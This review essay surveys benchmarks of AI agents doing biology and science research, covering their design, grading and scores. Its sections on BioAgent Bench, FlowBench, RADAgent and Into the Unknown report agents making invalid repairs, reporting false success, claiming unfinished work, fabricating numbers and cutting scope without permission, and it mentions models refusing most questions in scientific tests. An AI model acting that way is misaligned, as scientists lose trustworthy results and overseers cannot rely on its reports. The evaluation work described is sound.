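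*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example task about how lung cancer spreads. The data include maps of gene activity in the original tumour, along with DNA marks that show which cancer cells are related. The agent has to find the parts of the tumour most closely related to distant metastases, then name the biological processes that are more active there and those that are less active. An agent that ignores the DNA marks and matches cells by similar gene activity can easily pick the wrong region. The vocabulary for the answer also includes plausible wrong choices, such as blood vessel growth, which is common in cancer but isn't a reliable feature of these regions.

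LatchBio treated published claims only as candidates for the answer key. Its scientists tried to reproduce each claim from the data that the agent would receive, and they dropped many that they couldn't reproduce. Other scientists reviewed the tasks, and LatchBio looked for flaws in the questions by reading agents' attempts at them. This process guards against errors in the original papers better than BixBench3's does. However, as with BioMysteryBench's notebooks, confirming a known answer is easier than finding it, and neither LatchBio's benchmark nor BioMysteryBench reports how often experts reach the answer unaided.

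Three combinations of model and harness tied for the best result on SpatialBench-Long, each passing 8 of 72 attempts (11.1%). *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of 16 of 63 attempts (25.4%) on its benchmark, by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. It solved eight of the 21 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only two every time.

These pass rates aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 0.46 on BixBench3, which gives credit file by file, while LatchBio's graders reject an answer if any required part is wrong. LatchBio also added tempting wrong answers after seeing which shortcuts agents took, so the low scores are partly by design. Still, length alone doesn't determine difficulty, since agents scored low on LatchBio's tasks even though they typically finished them in about an hour or less. A SpatialBench-Long attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $2, a small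 fraction of the average on BixBench3.

Single steps of an analysis are easier than the whole. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on scBench, LatchBio's earlier set of 394 single-cell problems, each starting just before one step of an analysis. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 53%. If errors were independent, even an agent that got 53% of steps right would complete only 15% of three-step chains.

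Agents on scBench-Long often completed much of the analysis and then drew a conclusion that the data didn't support. In one task, they compared tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells found alone. Two sets of genes were more active in the attached cells. The increase in one set, linked to low oxygen, was consistent across patients. The other set was linked to an immune response, which could have started before or after the cells met, but the signal could also have been stray RNA from the immune cells. The correct answer leaves the explanation for this second signal open, and no agent passed the task. GeneBench-Pro can't detect this kind of overconfidence, because all its problems are meant to be answerable.

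### Damaged inputs and invalid repairs

An agent may also receive damaged or irrelevant files, and *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to them. The benchmark has ten common analyses, small enough to finish in four hours. With normal inputs, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, and three other models completed more than 90%. These figures measure completion more than correctness, because the model judge prioritized evidence that the agent had finished each step over the accuracy of its numbers.

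Fa and colleagues then altered the tasks in three ways:

- They corrupted an input file. The agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks.
- They added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. It used the decoy in two tasks, once because it loaded every file with a certain ending and once because it chose a database of viruses instead of bacteria.
- They padded the prompt with related but unnecessary text. Average completion fell by 28 percentage points.

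The agent didn't always stop when it noticed a corrupted file. In three of the seven tasks it went on to try another analysis or download other reference data, and in a fourth it continued until a program failed. These cases are clearer evidence of a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it than the GeneBench-Pro example, because the agent explicitly reported the problem. Downloading a replacement can be a sound way to repair a damaged reference file, but not a damaged measurement.

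The effect of padding is less certain. Completion fell to zero in three tasks, stayed the same in three others and rose by 75 points in one. Fa and colleagues ran each altered task only once, and results can vary widely between runs even when a task is unaltered. In their repeat runs with GPT-5.2, the lists of results from two runs shared on average only 43% of the items that appeared in either.

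An agent can also repair an analysis so that it runs to the end on data that are no longer valid. *FlowBench* measures this with broken pipelines (chains of programs that process data in sequence). An agent can fix some of the faults, but for the rest the only safe response is to stop and report the problem. Adam Cribbs reports in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* that, on the unfixable faults, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed an invalid repair in 50% of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed no invalid repairs and correctly refused in 75% of cases.

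An invalid repair is worse than a crash because it removes the error message that would have alerted a scientist. A general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain these repairs, since the same models all correctly declined when Kurjan and Cribbs asked them questions that the available results couldn't answer.

Cribbs concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily safer, because models built for extended reasoning were among the least safe. The published figures support this only weakly. Three of the four least safe models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and the safest model is newer and more capable than all three. The percentages are also consistent with as few as 12 attempts per model, in which case 50% and 42% differ by a single attempt.

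Cribbs recommends checking files with ordinary software that runs independently of the language model, so that a model can't approve its own broken work. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that analyses DNA sequencing data and checks the files saved on disk. Its developers switched off this check and introduced five faults. The system repaired a mistake in a script and replaced an outdated file correctly. When a program was missing, it retried the same step five times without calling its debugging agent. When a file of genetic variants was corrupt, it substituted the wrong file and reported success.

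## Grading free-form answers with rubrics

A program can check a gene name, a risk estimate or a table of counts against a reference answer, but it can't check advice that way. Suppose an antibody that should stain one kind of cell stains every cell on the slide. One scientist might suggest repeating the experiment on cells that lack the antibody's target, while another might suggest leaving the antibody out to see whether the dye sticks to cells by itself. Both suggestions are sensible, but a grader using an answer key that listed only one would mark the other wrong.

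It is easier to specify what good advice has in common. A good adviser here would suspect non-specific staining, propose a test that separates two explanations, and explain what each result would mean. A rubric turns such features into criteria worth points. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and xᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the normalized score is:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

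An answer that earns 18 of 25 points scores 0.72, whichever experiment it recommends. Some benchmarks also use rubrics for unsolved problems, which have no reference answer.

### How LifeSciBench works

OpenAI released LifeSciBench, its main rubric-based benchmark for biology, in June 2026. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks resemble requests to a colleague, such as to troubleshoot a test or decide whether a laboratory finding is likely to matter for patients. Just over half come with files, including images, tables and DNA sequences.

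The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader should be able to judge it from the answer alone. Where a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts consulted had to agree on the conclusions. This requirement makes the rubrics more trustworthy, but it also excludes questions on which informed scientists disagree, which may be the ones where a biologist most wants a second opinion.

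A separate group of 453 experts then rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work. A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. The experts didn't answer the tasks themselves, and Liu and colleagues report no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a good scientist would pass.

The model may browse the web but gets only one turn. If a request is unclear, the model has to guess what the scientist meant, because a reply that only asked a sensible clarifying question would earn few points or none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real use involves follow-up questions, but they chose a single turn because it is the usual practice and makes each task self-contained.

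### A cervical-cancer task

In one published example, the model receives a map of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It must sort the spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the "1–2 most promising" targeted therapies for the patient. It must also report how common each drug's target is inside and outside the tumour.

The published criteria add up to 76 points: 30 for the clusters, 21 for identifying five possible drug targets and describing one of them, and 25 for the recommendation. An answer that earns all the points for clusters and targets but gives no recommendation scores 51 points, or 67%, and fails.

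However, the published rubric is incomplete. It gives six points for statistics about the first target, F3, but omits similar criteria for the other four targets, according to a caption. If those are also worth six points per target, the full rubric has exactly 100 points, and the answer without a recommendation earns 75 and passes. The table compares this answer with two that recommend something, both of which include all the cluster points, the required statistics and the rubric's caveat about immune therapy.

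| Answer | Published criteria (76 points) | Estimated full rubric (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five targets, no recommendation | 67%, fail | 75%, pass |
| One recommended drug and its target | 62%, fail | 53%, fail |
| Two recommended drugs and their targets | 80%, pass | 73%, pass |

A doctor who asked for a recommendation would probably reject the first answer, but a bioinformatician might welcome it because most of the analysis is done. The second answer gives one therapy, which meets the prompt's request for "1–2", yet it fails on either count. It loses points for omitting targets that the prompt never asked for. Reviewers were supposed to remove such criteria, so it is surprising to find them in an example that OpenAI chose to publish.

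Another published task, which has a complete rubric, shows the same weakness more clearly. The model must judge whether an experiment in mice that carry human immune cells in their brains provides enough evidence to support an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Under the rubric, the correct answer is no, but that verdict is worth only 5 of the 72 points, and the rest are for identifying particular limitations of the experiment. A model could list every limitation, wrongly conclude that the evidence is sufficient, and still score 93%.

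Giving most of the points for reasons is sensible, because anyone can guess "no". But the pass mark depends only on the total, so no single criterion is essential. LatchBio's all-or-nothing grading avoids this, but it gives no credit for a nearly complete answer. A rubric could combine the two by requiring the correct verdict and awarding partial credit for the reasons.

### LifeSciBench scores

Liu and colleagues tested five models. The best, GPT-Rosalind, is a version of OpenAI's technology specialised for the life sciences.

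| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

The average score is much higher than the pass rate because models often complete part of a task. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed fewer than a fifth of its attempts. Every model failed the same 171 tasks (22.8% of the total) on every attempt. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how many of those are very hard and how many have rubrics that a sound answer can't satisfy.

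OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* says that the company designed the benchmark to measure and improve this model. GPT-Rosalind may therefore lead partly because OpenAI developed it for the kinds of work in the benchmark, which would benefit users who do that work but make the comparison with Gemini and Grok less fair. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the best score on 214 tasks.

Results also varied by type of task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of tasks about what laboratory evidence means for patients, but only 24.0% of those requiring an exact sequence or chemical structure and 14.8% of those requiring a number. It passed 45.1% of tasks without files or links and 28.1% of tasks with them.

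OpenAI takes this as a sign that models are relatively strong at structured scientific judgement and weak at exact work. It concedes that the grading may also be stricter for exact answers.

A model can lose all credit on a numerical criterion for one wrong digit, but it can phrase a general caveat about a mouse experiment in many acceptable ways.

Newer results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol without specifying whether these are average scores or pass rates. Both figures are less than three points above GPT-Rosalind's average score but about 24 points above its pass rate. A footnote calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the tasks may have changed too. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable models because they refused most of the questions in this and two other scientific tests.

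### FrontierScience

FrontierScience, also from OpenAI, covers physics, chemistry and biology. It has 60 research tasks and 100 short-answer questions in the style of the international science olympiads. OpenAI describes the research tasks as self-contained work at the level of a PhD scientist or PhD student, and grades each on a 10-point rubric. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, each research task should take at least three to five hours.

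*FrontierScience* (2026) uses rubrics for a somewhat different purpose: to grade the steps of a solution as well as the final answer, so a model that sets up a problem correctly but slips near the end still earns points. Every task is worth 10 points, which makes scores easier to compare across tasks than in LifeSciBench, where totals vary. The tasks are text-only and the models had no web access, so the benchmark tests reasoning more than the handling of files and sources.

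When FrontierScience launched, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Those scores are about a year old, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes no FrontierScience result, so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform. As with GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI used its own models to filter out easy questions, which may have put those models at a slight disadvantage.

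### Checking a model judge

Grading one model's answers to all 750 LifeSciBench tasks requires about 19,000 decisions, so developers usually use a model judge. To check the judge, they ask experts to grade a sample of the same answers with the same rubrics. Liu and colleagues describe such a check, which compares the two sets of scores by correlation, average difference and agreement on which answers pass, but they don't publish the results.

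Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. A judge that scored every answer ten percentage points too high would correlate perfectly with the experts but pass answers they had scored at 60% to 69%. Pass/fail agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If experts passed 36% of answers, a judge that failed everything would agree with them 64% of the time.

Model judges can mistake a longer answer for a better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. Two of the three judges usually preferred the padded version, while GPT-4, the strongest, rarely did. A rubric should reduce this problem, because repeating a point doesn't meet any more criteria.

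A longer answer with more claims has more chances to match a criterion. Liu and colleagues allow for criteria that deduct points, but their published examples include none. In the cervical-cancer task, a model could add a sixth, unsuitable drug target without losing points. In the Alzheimer's task, six criteria, together worth half the points, concern the immune system outside the brain, so a scientist who made that point once, briefly, could score well below a model that spelled out every consequence. OpenAI adjusts for length when it reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but mentions no such adjustment for LifeSciBench.

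GPT-5 graded the answers to FrontierScience's research tasks, including those of its successor, GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues warn that a judge may favour models from its own family. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of this bias but had too little data to confirm it. Grading by specific criteria leaves less room for it than grading by a general impression of quality. Developers could measure any remaining bias by having a rival company's model grade the same answers and comparing the rankings.

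**Valid answers outside the rubric.** A judge that applies a rubric faithfully gives no credit for a good idea that the rubric's author didn't list. For example, the rubric in the cervical-cancer task awards nothing for recommending F3, although American regulators have approved a drug that targets it, tisotumab vedotin, for some advanced cervical cancers. Leaving out F3 could be justified, because the prompt asks for targets that differ between the tumour and the tissue outside it, and F3 also appears in 80–90% of the spots outside the tumour. But many oncologists would still expect a good answer to discuss the drug.

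Comparing the judge with experts won't reveal this error if the experts must use the same rubric, because they will withhold the points too. A better check would be to have some experts grade the answers without the rubric, then examine the cases where their grades differ from the rubric-based ones.

### Judging research proposals

A specific rubric shifts most of the judgement from the grader to the rubric's author. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge without such a rubric by asking them which of two research proposals is better. The proposals were about AI safety, so the results may not carry over to biology.

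Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, four to a question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some had misread a proposal, but more often they disagreed about whether a technique would work or how much weight to give novelty and practicality.

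Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen labels 77% of the time. These pairs are fairly clear-cut, however, and the researchers' initial agreement suggests that they would agree much less often on an ordinary pair.

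The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. A model guessing at random would do that well on 92 pairs about 3% of the time, so if all 19 were guessing independently, the best would reach 60% about 40% of the time. Some of Fable 5's lead is probably real, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

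Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

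Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of agents. The lowest score was about 41%, within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error on each score at about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank most of the models.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had made a serious effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. A funding panel would normally take longer, and a model that could look up earlier work might find that somebody had already tried an idea.

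Another difficulty is that an answer can match researchers' views and still be wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by grading models on the results of the experiments they choose. In each of its eight AI research tasks, the model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Sherburn compares how much computing each model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert, so a model that needs half as much has a multiplier of two.

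Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the experts at choosing experiments, even though other leading models could barely predict which proposals researchers would prefer. The two findings are compatible because a model in TasteVal can correct a poor first choice once it sees the result, while a model in TASTE gets no feedback. Grading by results is practical in AI research, where an experiment may take hours on a computer. An experiment on living cells can take weeks and needs someone to carry it out, so biologists will probably have to rely on rubrics and expert opinion for much of their grading.

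## Research problems that have no known answer

To write an answer key or a detailed rubric, an examiner has to know roughly what a good answer looks like. In a real research project, nobody knows the result until someone has done the work. A grader can still check whether a study is honest and complete and does what the scientist who proposed it asked for.

### Agreeing on the standard in advance

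Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also stated the conditions a successful follow-up paper would have to meet. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. None is in biology, and an agent can do all of them on a computer.

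One problem builds on a 2022 finding that people judge a large difference between two colours to be smaller than the sum of the small steps between them. The agent has to choose its own experiment to test whether this effect follows the eye's separate types of colour receptor or applies to all large differences. About half of the problems are exploratory, while others ask for an improvement, such as an algorithm that needs fewer computing resources.

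The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and can search the internet. It has no time limit, and for six of the problems it has a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. It must hand in a paper, the code behind it and the logs the code produced. In early trials agents often stopped before finishing, so Lee and colleagues restarted each one up to five times and told it to review its work.

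Claude Opus 5 drafted two rubrics from the scientists' conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the task descriptions and rubrics. One rubric covers integrity, meaning whether a reader can trust the work, for instance whether every number in the paper can be traced to a log. The other is specific to the research direction and covers completeness (the required files and sections are there) and sufficiency (the paper meets the scientist's conditions for success). A submission is valid only if it passes every criterion in all three checks. The agent can read all the conditions before it starts, so hidden requirements can't explain its failures.

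Fixing the question in advance makes the work gradable but, as with BixBench3, leaves out the choice of what to study.

### No valid papers

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. None was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. Each cell in the table shows how many of 15 submissions passed every criterion, followed by how many passed at least 90% of the criteria.

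| Agent's model | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The looser 90% rule raises the totals to 31 submissions for integrity, 15 for completeness and 12 for sufficiency. A submission must still pass all three checks, so the table implies that at most eight of the 135 would be valid: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

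All-or-nothing grading turns small shortfalls into complete failures. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the criteria in the direction-specific rubrics. At that rate, it would pass all of 20 independent criteria only about 3% of the time, so the zeros in the table are compatible with papers that got most things right. Scientists may still not be able to use such papers, because one missing comparison can undermine a paper's conclusion.

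Nobody has pursued these directions before, so there is no human paper to grade by the same rules. A good scientist might well fail some of the criteria too. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The required records include a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and separate logs for each repeat of a training run, which many published papers lack.

No submission passed the sufficiency check under the strict rule, even though that check leaves out the required files, so missing files can't explain all the failures. Lee and colleagues found that 120 submissions didn't meet the method requirements, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 83 missed scientific targets that the scientist had set.

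### Untraceable results

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work. Agents also used data during development that they should have kept for the final test. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing submissions as "not honest", but a false statement in a paper can also come from carelessness. Only two submissions contained the plainest kind of fabrication, in which numbers typed into the code were presented as calculated results.

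Claude Fable 5 made a mistake that shows how a false claim can arise without fabrication. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but took the list of expected runs from the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were finished, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the same program and repeated the error.

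Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking of this kind in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

Some of these faults are more serious than others. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one in one test but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on three new materials. It then reported these limitations in a paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, because the agent stopped pursuing the stated objective. A human scientist might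 do the same after enough failed attempts, and that paper would be more useful to readers than one that hid the problem.

The example also shows why it is difficult to set targets for unsolved problems. The scientists believe their directions are promising, but nobody has shown that every target is reachable. If an improvement is impossible, every agent will fail the sufficiency check, including one that honestly reports a negative result. This matters less for the exploratory problems, where a well-supported answer can count whether it is positive or negative.

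Working longer didn't reliably lead to higher scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for a median of 2.9 hours, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on both rubrics. For any one agent, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between time spent on a problem and score.

### A contestant as judge

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own. It ran in Codex, the same harness it used as a contestant, and graded each submission four times. A criterion passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were positive.

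The judge could have inflated GPT-6 Astra's 11 integrity passes by favouring its own style. Such favouritism can't explain the main result, because the judge also rejected all 15 of GPT-6 Astra's papers, but it could more easily have affected the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, passed the strict integrity check on two more problems than Claude Opus 5.5. However, the two tied under the 90% rule, and Opus 5.5 passed a slightly larger share of the individual criteria (90.4% against 88.7%).

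Lee and colleagues checked the judge against human experts. They gave each original author three anonymous follow-ups, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the authors' criticisms with the judge's verdicts.

| What the experts assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its research goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
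| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The rubrics were meant to measure the first of these, and agreement on it is high. The lower figures for quality suggest that a paper could meet every criterion and still disappoint the scientist who wrote the rubric.

None of these follow-ups came from GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison can't show whether the judge favours its own work. Because the comparison starts from faults that experts noticed, it measures how often the judge misses a real fault, but not how often the judge objects to something an expert would accept. Mistaken objections are the greater threat to a result of zero valid papers, since one is enough to fail a submission. Experts could measure them by reviewing a sample of the criteria that the judge marked as failed.

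In a second check, GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an alternative judge, did so for only 57.7%. Consistency doesn't rule out bias, because a judge can make the same mistake four times. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on integrity also varied between runs for about one submission in seven, so its own integrity score of 11 out of 15 could easily have been a point or two higher or lower. The published fault categories account for at most two of its four integrity failures. Tied votes, which count as failures, may explain the others.

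### Calculations with one right answer

GPT-6 Astra did far better on unpublished problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 of them from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer.

Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. For example, one problem is based on a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime but requires a similar result in four dimensions. The agent has to recognise the theory from a short prompt, adapt the equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The answers are new, but Chandra and colleagues call the work "turn-the-crank" research because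 it applies known techniques and requires little originality.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both got 46 right. Each agent had only one run, so a difference of three problems is too small to show that web access helped GPT-6 Astra or that GPT-6 Astra is better than Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature.

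With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which every other agent also failed. The agents had to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the prompt.

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several other mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the agent's. This is good evidence of skill, since the agent was right where specialists had been wrong. It also shows that checking a strong agent's disagreements can improve an answer key. However, nobody would have had the same reason to recheck answers on which the agent and the expert agreed. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely, though there is no sign that such errors were common.

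Comparing 49 correct answers out of 50 with no valid papers out of 15 exaggerates the gap between calculation and research. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answer, so an agent that kept poor records or skipped a check could still get full marks. Lee and colleagues would fail a paper with a correct finding if its logs were missing. It is fairer to compare GPT-6 Astra's physics score with its four passes out of 15 on sufficiency under the 90% rule. That is still far below 49 out of 50, although the two benchmarks also cover different fields.

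Together, the results show that an agent can excel at specialised calculations and still fail to turn a research idea into a trustworthy paper. Missing scientific knowledge, poor planning, weak checking of its own work or bad record-keeping could each cause this failure, and the final scores don't distinguish between them.

Chandra and colleagues make a similar distinction within physics. A calculation comes late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a useful question about it and found a way to answer that question mathematically. In their experience, agents tend to propose problems full of details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

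The point about switching problems conflicts with one of the standards in *Into the Unknown*, which counts an agent as failing to follow the scientist's direction if it replaces its assigned task with a simpler one. Lee and colleagues accept, though, that such changes can be reasonable in research. A change of plan is good judgement rather than an excuse if the new question is still worth answering, and a rubric that fixes the question in advance can't assess that.

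### Private results and new methods

Another way to keep answers out of training data is to ask about finished but unpublished experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory test of this kind called Bio-Probe. Turner (2026) quotes its design in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Seven academics supplied 21 private results from experiments they had carried out in 2025 or 2026. In each trial, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

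This comes closer to testing scientific judgement than asking which project researchers chose next, because the experiment's result doesn't depend on fashion or funding. A useful score would also have to reward honest probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a prediction of 50% gets 0.25 either way.

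Even so, 21 results are very few. If each provided one yes-or-no question, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. Scientists also tend to test ideas they expect to work. If 15 of the 21 hypotheses succeeded, a model that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time without using any biology. A fair comparison would therefore need the success rate of the hypotheses, and preferably predictions from biologists who hadn't seen the results.

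EUREKA-Bench, also exploratory, tests whether a model can invent and implement new methods for making predictions in computational biology, such as what an enzyme does or how stable a protein is. One score measures how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and another measures how novel the method is.

Keeping the accuracy and novelty scores separate is sensible because an average could make a model look moderately creative when it had only tuned a standard method to high accuracy, or proposed something strange that doesn't work. Accuracy is easy to check against the hidden results, but novelty is harder to judge because the grader has to know the existing methods well enough to recognise an old idea under a new name.

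OpenAI considers this kind of creativity relevant to safety because it might lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. Turner gives no scores for Bio-Probe or EUREKA-Bench, and their designs alone are not evidence that GPT-6.2 can predict experiments or invent useful methods.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Even a real discovery can be disputed as evidence of an agent's scientific ability. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the announcement soon led to a dispute over how much of the discovery was new and how much of it was Claude's.

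Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying.

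If Anthropic's account is right, the agents may have independently rediscovered what specialists had already found. That would still be impressive, and the agreement would make it more likely that the pattern in the DNA is real. If information did pass from the Copenhagen team to the search, the result would be much weaker evidence of the agents' ability, and the agreement would add little support for the pattern. An outsider can't tell these cases apart by reading the finding. A literature search would not have revealed the earlier work either, so a claim that a result is new to science usually means only that nobody has published it.

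Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. People can influence a search by choosing the database, describing what an interesting pattern would look like, or picking one promising lead from a long list. In any of these ways, they could supply much of the scientific judgement even if agents did all the searching. A dated record of the instructions and discarded leads would help settle how much credit the agents deserve. Lee and colleagues require similar records from their contestants.

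A single success also doesn't give a pass rate. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, the search took almost 20,000 agent-hours. Unlike a benchmark, which also counts failures, one finding doesn't show how many other searches led nowhere, or how often a biologist would waste time following up a false lead.

As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests a function, but related enzymes can do different things. Researchers can't tell from the DNA sequence alone whether the system would be useful for editing genes, so they will have to test it in a laboratory.

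## Tests of laboratory work

By the time a dataset reaches a benchmark such as BioMysteryBench, researchers have repeated the failed runs, discarded the unusable images and published the rest. A biologist in the lab has to interpret the evidence before this clean-up. A band in an image may be so faint that two colleagues disagree about whether it is there. One test may indicate that a bacterium carries the intended gene and another that it doesn't, and the biologist has to decide which to repeat.

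Equipment and physical skill add further causes of failure. A worn pipette may deliver less liquid than its setting shows, and a beginner may kill cells by handling them roughly while following the written instructions exactly. An agent that works only with text and files won't know about either problem unless someone reports it. Beginners also face obstacles besides poor technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models often gave novices wrong advice.

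### Reading raw results

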